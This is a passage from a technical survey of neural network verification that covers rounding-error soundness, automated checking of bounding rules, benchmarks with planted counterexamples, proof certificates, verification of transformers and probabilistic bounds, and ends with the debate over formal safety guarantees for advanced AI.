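Murray's own certifier limits this growth by using the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. For the random network, this factor is about 2 instead of 25. The certifier requires the margin to exceed L·ε by enough to cover the rounding error anywhere within the radius. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

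This certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's search had refuted, and it took only milliseconds per image. The allowance reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where Murray recovered most of the loss by measuring the network's values in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. The certifier certified more images than GPUPoly on four of the five networks and almost as many on the fifth. The method works only for fully connected networks whose activations introduce no rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh.

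Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't affect its result. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a number s and weights to multiples of a number t. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s·t. If the total rounding error is always less than half of s·t, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s·t recovers the exact sum on any machine.

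### Checking the transformers

A bounding rule can be wrong even in exact arithmetic. For example, the line that joins a function's values at l and u is not always an upper bound for HardSigmoid, which equals 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1. When l = −4 and u = 4, the line reaches only 7/8 at 3, where the function is already 1. The line is a valid upper bound whenever u is at most 3, so a few tests could easily miss the error.

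ProveSound, which Avaljot Singh and colleagues presented in 2025, finds such errors automatically. A developer writes the rule as equations in a small language called ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then builds a symbolic network containing only the neurons that the rule mentions, with unknown values and bounds. For the example above, it asks whether there are numbers l, x and u such that

l ≤ x ≤ u and HardSigmoid(x) > the upper line at x.

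An automatic solver for logical and arithmetic constraints finds the solution −4, 3 and 4, which shows that the rule is unsound. When l < 3 < u, drawing the line through (3, 1) instead of the endpoint at u corrects the error. For a correct rule, the solver can prove that no solution exists, which establishes soundness for all bounds.

This check makes it safe to accept rules from an unreliable source. In Gu and colleagues' system, a language model proposes several rules in each round. A program checks their syntax and types, a second model repairs any errors, and ProveSound tests the rules that remain. If none is sound, the system keeps the one closest to being sound and shows it to the first model in the next round, with a counterexample.

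Gu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search finds a sound rule after finitely many rounds, but in practice the system limits the number of attempts, so it can fail. For the HardSigmoid rule, they used the open model Llama 4 Maverick and gave it only two finished rules as examples, one for addition and one for affine maps. For common activations, the system's rules were about as precise as handwritten ones.

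A sound rule isn't necessarily useful, since a rule that always returns "any value" is sound. The proof also covers only the equations, not the code a compiler generates from them, which rounds numbers.

This kind of checking is easier for networks than for programs. Gu and colleagues note that the shapes in network analysis are bounded, whereas program analysers often have to handle unbounded ones. Program analysis has nevertheless gone further in verifying complete tools. In 2015 Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues presented Verasco, an analyser for C programs, with a computer-checked proof that the analyser is sound.

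### Benchmarks with known answers

Testing can reveal errors in a verifier's code without a proof. The simplest test runs the network on random inputs and checks that every neuron stays within its computed bounds. The verifier ACT includes such a test. If a tool reported that f in the running example never exceeds 1.9, evaluating f at (1, 0) would expose the mistake. But random inputs can easily miss smaller errors.

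For most competition queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU avoids this problem because its designer knows which 50 of its 100 formulas have a solution.

Zhou and colleagues introduced SoundnessBench in 2024 to test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. They train a network to violate the property at a chosen point while resisting the usual attacks, so a verifier can't rely on an attack to find the violation. Because the violation is known to exist, any verifier that reports a proof must be wrong. Tsao and Talbot cite this work as evidence of soundness problems in Marabou. The 2026 competition included a version of the benchmark with 60 queries.

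Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in that competition's regular track, spread over eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

This count includes both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. SobolBox reports a property as proved if it finds no violation among sampled inputs, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI programming assistant, had no incorrect results, but the competition can't detect false proofs on queries where no tool finds a counterexample.

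Tools can also give different results because they parse a query differently. The competition's first format for specifications had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar and shared parsers.

Even checking a counterexample involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted points that violated a specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the running example, the maximum of f is 2, so f is always below 2.00005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1, 0) would count as a counterexample to that bound.

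Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to refute another tool's proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, though a point very close to the boundary could still give a different result on another machine.

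### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier proves a property, it normally gives only a one-word result. It can instead record the key steps of the proof for a small independent program to check. If that checker is correct, it will reject an invalid proof even when the much larger verifier has errors.

For the claim that f never exceeds 2.5 in the running example, a certificate could list three cases:

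- **z1 ≤ 0:** f ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0:** f = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0:** f = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows from the network's weights and the ReLU lines. It doesn't need a record of how the verifier chose the splits, and it doesn't receive the bounds that failed.

Certificates for real networks can be large. If a search ends with 2,000 cases and the verifier chooses a number for each of 5,000 unstable neurons in every case, the certificate contains 10 million numbers, which take up 40 megabytes in 32-bit format. It must also justify the bounds l and u of every neuron, since the lines around each ReLU depend on them. The checker doesn't repeat the search, but it must recompute every final bound, using either exact fractions, which are slow, or outward rounding.

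In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added certificates to Marabou. Producing them added little to the running time on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. These networks have only 300 neurons each, so the result doesn't show that certificates are practical for large image classifiers.

Solvers for logical formulas have produced certificates for years, and the main contest for these solvers requires a certificate when a solver reports that a formula has no solution. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar requirement for network verifiers as a long-term goal.

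A certificate only covers the network that the checker models. If the checker treats the network as a function on real numbers, it can correctly confirm a certificate even though the deployed network, which rounds its results, has a counterexample. This happened with the formally verified certifier that Murray tested. To rule this out, the certificate must also allow for the deployed network's rounding.

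## Which properties and which models can be bounded

A proof can be valid, even accounting for every rounding error, and still establish something of little use. Program analysts rarely had this problem, because faults such as division by zero and overflow are errors in any program. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, sums up safety properties as "nothing bad ever happens". A single run that goes wrong refutes such a property.

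For an image classifier, the bad event is a wrong answer, but nobody has a formula for the right answer. Bollig names robustness and fairness as properties that people can specify formally, but these may miss what matters. One version of fairness requires that two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that a developer can trivially meet this requirement by hiding gender from the network, which is not enough to make the decisions fair.

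### What a box of pixels covers

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. Local robustness compares images, so it doesn't require a definition of a seven. If a person has labelled one image as a seven, it is hard to dispute that any image within a small enough distance ε is also a seven, because the two look the same.

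With ε = 0.1, the box around an MNIST image contains every pattern of faint noise, including the worst one an attacker could choose. But it doesn't contain the same digit moved one pixel to the side, because that shift turns black pixels white at the edge of a stroke, a change of nearly 1. A thicker pen or a slight tilt also takes the image out of the box. An analyser can cover some of these changes if someone writes them as formulas. For example, the 2019 paper on DeepPoly proved robustness to rotations. But no one has a complete list of the ways handwriting can vary, let alone the ways photographs can.

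A proof about a recorded image also almost never covers a new one. Two people's handwritten sevens nearly always differ at some pixel by almost the full range of brightness, so a new image falls outside the box around an old one. Certified accuracy still gives a statistical estimate for new images from the same source as the test set.

One could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This would prove that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust at every radius.

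### Aircraft networks

Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities, as they are for the ACAS Xu networks. These networks compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice that takes up too much storage for certified aircraft hardware. Properties such as the one in the first section, about a distant and slow intruder, concern the advice at a single instant, but passengers care about whether the aircraft collide.

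In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used network verifiers to bound the networks' advice, then computed every way an encounter could unfold, assuming limits on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed these limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. They could restore the safety guarantee by changing the controller, for example by lowering its penalty for issuing an alert.

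In about 20% of air transport accidents, the aircraft runs off the runway during landing, according to *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software* (Urban, 2024). A system that warns of this has to estimate the braking distance quickly, so engineers train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate a slower simulation.

*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial Urban gave at Airbus, analyses a toy surrogate with six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope) and four layers of three ReLU neurons. The surrogate recommends landing if the estimated distance is shorter than the runway, here 2,500. The property to check is that it recommends landing for every combination of inputs in the permitted ranges. The table converts the published bounds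 into bounds on the estimated distance.

| Domain | Lower bound | Upper bound | Proves the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 | 5,586 | No |
| Symbolic | 0 | 5,586 | No |
| DeepPoly | −2,036 | 3,212 | No |
| Symbolic and DeepPoly together | 0 | 2,165 | Yes |

The symbolic domain substitutes formulas through stable neurons and starts over at each unstable one. Intersecting only its final range with DeepPoly's would give an upper bound of 3,212, which is still too high. The combined analysis succeeds because the two domains exchange bounds at every neuron, as in the reduced products of program analysis.

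Urban also checks whether the recommendation stays the same when only the altitude changes, this time with a runway length of 1,864. This is a hyperproperty, a property that compares several runs. The analyser cuts the input space into pieces, looks for pieces where both recommendations are possible, and works backwards from the outputs there. With the finer of two subdivisions, DeepPoly settled the whole input space in under three seconds, while boxes had settled 84% after 65 seconds. The property is false, because for one setting of the other five inputs, moving the altitude from its lowest to its highest value raises the estimate from 1,656 to just over 1,864, which changes the recommendation.

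Both queries concern the network's estimate, not the distance the aircraft needs, so a surrogate that always returned 100 would satisfy both. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* comes closer to the real requirement. It defines safety as never estimating less than the reference simulation, but its bounds hold only with high probability. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists partial monotonicity as another requirement for surrogates, which could mean, for instance, that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter estimate.

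Controllers that use cameras again raise the problem of defining what an image shows. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) avoids this in an emergency braking system by replacing the camera with a generative network, which draws the scene from the distance to the car ahead and four other numbers. The verifier can then check a property defined by distances and speeds, that the car stops before it reaches the one in front. Analysing more than three time steps at once was impractical. The proof covers only images that the generative network can draw, and a real camera may record others.

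### Texts as inputs

Language models take discrete inputs, and there are too many to list. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only run the model has to try every input in the worst case, because the model might violate the property on any input it skips.

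An analyser that reads the weights can cover many texts at once. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay the same or change to one of four synonyms, there are about 10¹⁴ possible sentences. The analyser can draw a box around the five embeddings for each position and propagate all the boxes in a single pass. Robin Jia and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to certify small text classifiers. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) deals instead with the texts that a limited number of character edits can produce.

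These are still robustness properties of classifiers. A requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" covers all prompts and has no formal definition of a violation. Limiting how fast the model's output can change anywhere is one way to try to cover all prompts, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that training with such a limit weakens the selective attention that makes transformers useful, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the loss.

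### Attention and the largest transformers

An attention layer updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer multiplies by a third set of input-dependent vectors. Linear bounds are exact for sums but must approximate products of two uncertain numbers.

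Bounding each attention weight separately loses more precision. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first two intervals both contain 0.5, so an analyser that uses only the intervals can't prove that the first weight is larger than the second. But attention weights always add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

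Zhang and colleagues build this constraint into a generalised zonotope whose noise terms can be multiplied, so products of scores stay exact until the description has to be shortened. They applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to study which earlier token an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) weights most. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer that attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences, allowing every coordinate of every embedding to change by up to 0.0005. For one head, they proved that the most-weighted token stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but for the other they could prove this for only one.

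These first-layer results follow from closed formulas. For later layers and the model's output, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers by a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and multiply this estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a larger error could still lie between the samples. The paper calls these results sound, but they are not sound in the sense used here. It also gives a provable error bound, which is much looser.

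The method also ran on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. It certified 41.1% of the cases, while attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. GPT-3, released in 2020, is about 500 times as large.

The perturbations are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving each coordinate by 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the original text is the only text in the certified set. The result may help researchers understand an attention head, but it doesn't cover the model's response to any other prompt.

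*BlockCert* (2025) applies to a larger model, TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters. It certifies local limits on how fast the outputs of selected sublayers can change as their inputs change. For the whole model, it combines a theorem formalised in Lean with error bounds measured on a set of prompts, and it assumes the limits it can't prove. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion about the model is only as reliable as those measurements and assumptions.

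The vision transformers in the 2026 competition were small but difficult, so parameter count alone doesn't explain these limits. Memory is another obstacle for large models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights and bound coefficients of a very wide layer between two graphics processors, which halved the peak memory on each. For deeper networks, their method had to fall back on intervals in places, and on a six-layer network some output bounds changed by more than 700. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds identical to the last bit but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

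### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers small enough to check completely. Each has one attention layer and should return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so the task has an exact specification. The researchers wanted a proven lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

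The longest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, about 99.9% on average, but each additional number in the input would make the proof 64 times longer.

A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the model works. The attention layer gives larger numbers more weight, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight to the output. The proof can therefore group inputs by a few important numbers and bound the effect of the others, which takes on the order of 64³ cases, or about 262,000. This still guarantees an accuracy above 95%. Even shorter proofs replace the model's matrices with simpler ones and bound the error this introduces. The better ones guarantee an accuracy just over 80%, and the shortest less than 50%.

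Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for a given length. The main obstacle was the small, patternless part of each matrix not covered by the account. In the real model these errors partly cancel, but a short proof has to use the worst case for each one and add them up. Interval analysis loses precision in deep networks for the same reason.

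Program analysts also get short proofs by finding the right invariant, but they have source code that a person wrote to be understood. Here researchers first had to work out the algorithm from the model's several thousand weights.

### Bounding probabilities instead

A worst-case proof fails if even one input in the set violates the property. If violations are rare and no one is searching for them, a bound on their probability may be more useful. Boetius and colleagues compute such bounds by splitting the input set into pieces and adding up the probabilities of those where they can prove that the property always holds or always fails.

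Suppose the inputs of the running example are uniformly distributed over the box, and we want the probability that f exceeds 1.5. Linear bounds prove that f is at most 4/3 where x1 ≤ 0, so f never exceeds 1.5 in that half of the box. They also prove that f is at least 1.6 where x1 ≥ 0.8, so f always exceeds 1.5 in that tenth of the box. The probability is therefore between 10% and 50%, and splitting the box further would bring both limits closer to the exact value of 9/64, or about 14%.

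On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu networks, this method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Its bounds are certain, but only for the stated input distribution. They give no protection against an attacker who picks inputs from the remaining few per cent. Nobody can write down the input distribution for photographs.

Sampling methods also give bounds that hold only with high probability. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed further in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original network. Cohen and his colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given certificate is wrong.

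Probabilistic abstract interpretation describes average behaviour and is not safe in the classical sense, as Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) state in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*. They represent probability distributions as vectors and replace the Galois connection with a pair of linear maps. One map merges values into groups, and the other spreads each group's probability evenly over its members.

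The method has been applied to an MNIST classifier with 887,530 parameters. Dividing each image into 16 blocks, each entirely dark or entirely bright, reduces the number of possible images from 256⁷⁸⁴ to 65,536. The analysis can suggest, for instance, that a bright top left corner favours the answer 3. But it proves nothing about the classifier's behaviour on real digits, because they don't consist of 16 uniform blocks.

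*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes a related domain that passes only the centre of each group of inputs through the network. If −1 and 1 are equally likely and form one group, the group's centre is 0, which ReLU maps to 0. The true average after ReLU is 0.5, and the method gives no bound on this error.

Using probabilities also allows sound statements about text generation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a randomly sampled response to one fixed prompt has a given property. Its program builds a tree of possible responses and tracks the probability of the unfinished branches. Suppose 60% of the probability belongs to finished, acceptable responses, 30% to responses that already violate the property, and 10% to unfinished ones. The probability of a violation is then between 30% and 40%,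 and extending the unfinished branches narrows this range.

The program obtains next-token probabilities by running the model normally, so it doesn't need to relax attention or softmax. This allowed Wadhwa and colleagues to test five popular language models. Their method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model. Each analysis covers one prompt rather than a set of inputs, so a different wording needs a new analysis. Someone also still has to specify the property by writing a program that decides whether a response violates it.

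### The debate over guarantees for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors argued that AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic need quantitative safety guarantees, which testing alone can't provide. One of the co-authors is Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
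- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The poor bounds on transformers are not a decisive objection to the proposal, because it doesn't necessarily require bounds on a large network. An AI system could propose a plan or a small controller together with a proof, and people would use it only if an independent checker accepted the proof. The system of Gu and colleagues already works this way on a small scale, since nobody has to prove anything about the language model that writes its bounding rules.

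Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a model of the world, and Dickson argues that for the most serious threats, neither the models nor the data to run them are detailed enough. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in 2025 that it never offered certainty about the world. Engineers already certify aircraft and power stations using imperfect models with safety margins. A formal framework at least makes the assumptions explicit so others can challenge them.

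The aircraft and driving examples support both sides. They show that proofs about physical outcomes are possible when the physics is well understood and the property is a distance or a speed. But adding a safety margin to the world model can make the proof fail, as happened when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a wider range of aircraft movements and found unsafe encounters. Ammann's reply also leaves the specification problem open for general-purpose assistants, because a margin can compensate for an inaccurate model but not for a missing definition of harm.

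Later work on language models has mostly narrowed the question. Wadhwa and colleagues fix the prompt, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends limiting verification to sets of texts that a formal grammar or logical constraint can describe. A model that fills in forms or issues commands in a fixed format might meet that condition, but a model that holds open conversations does not.
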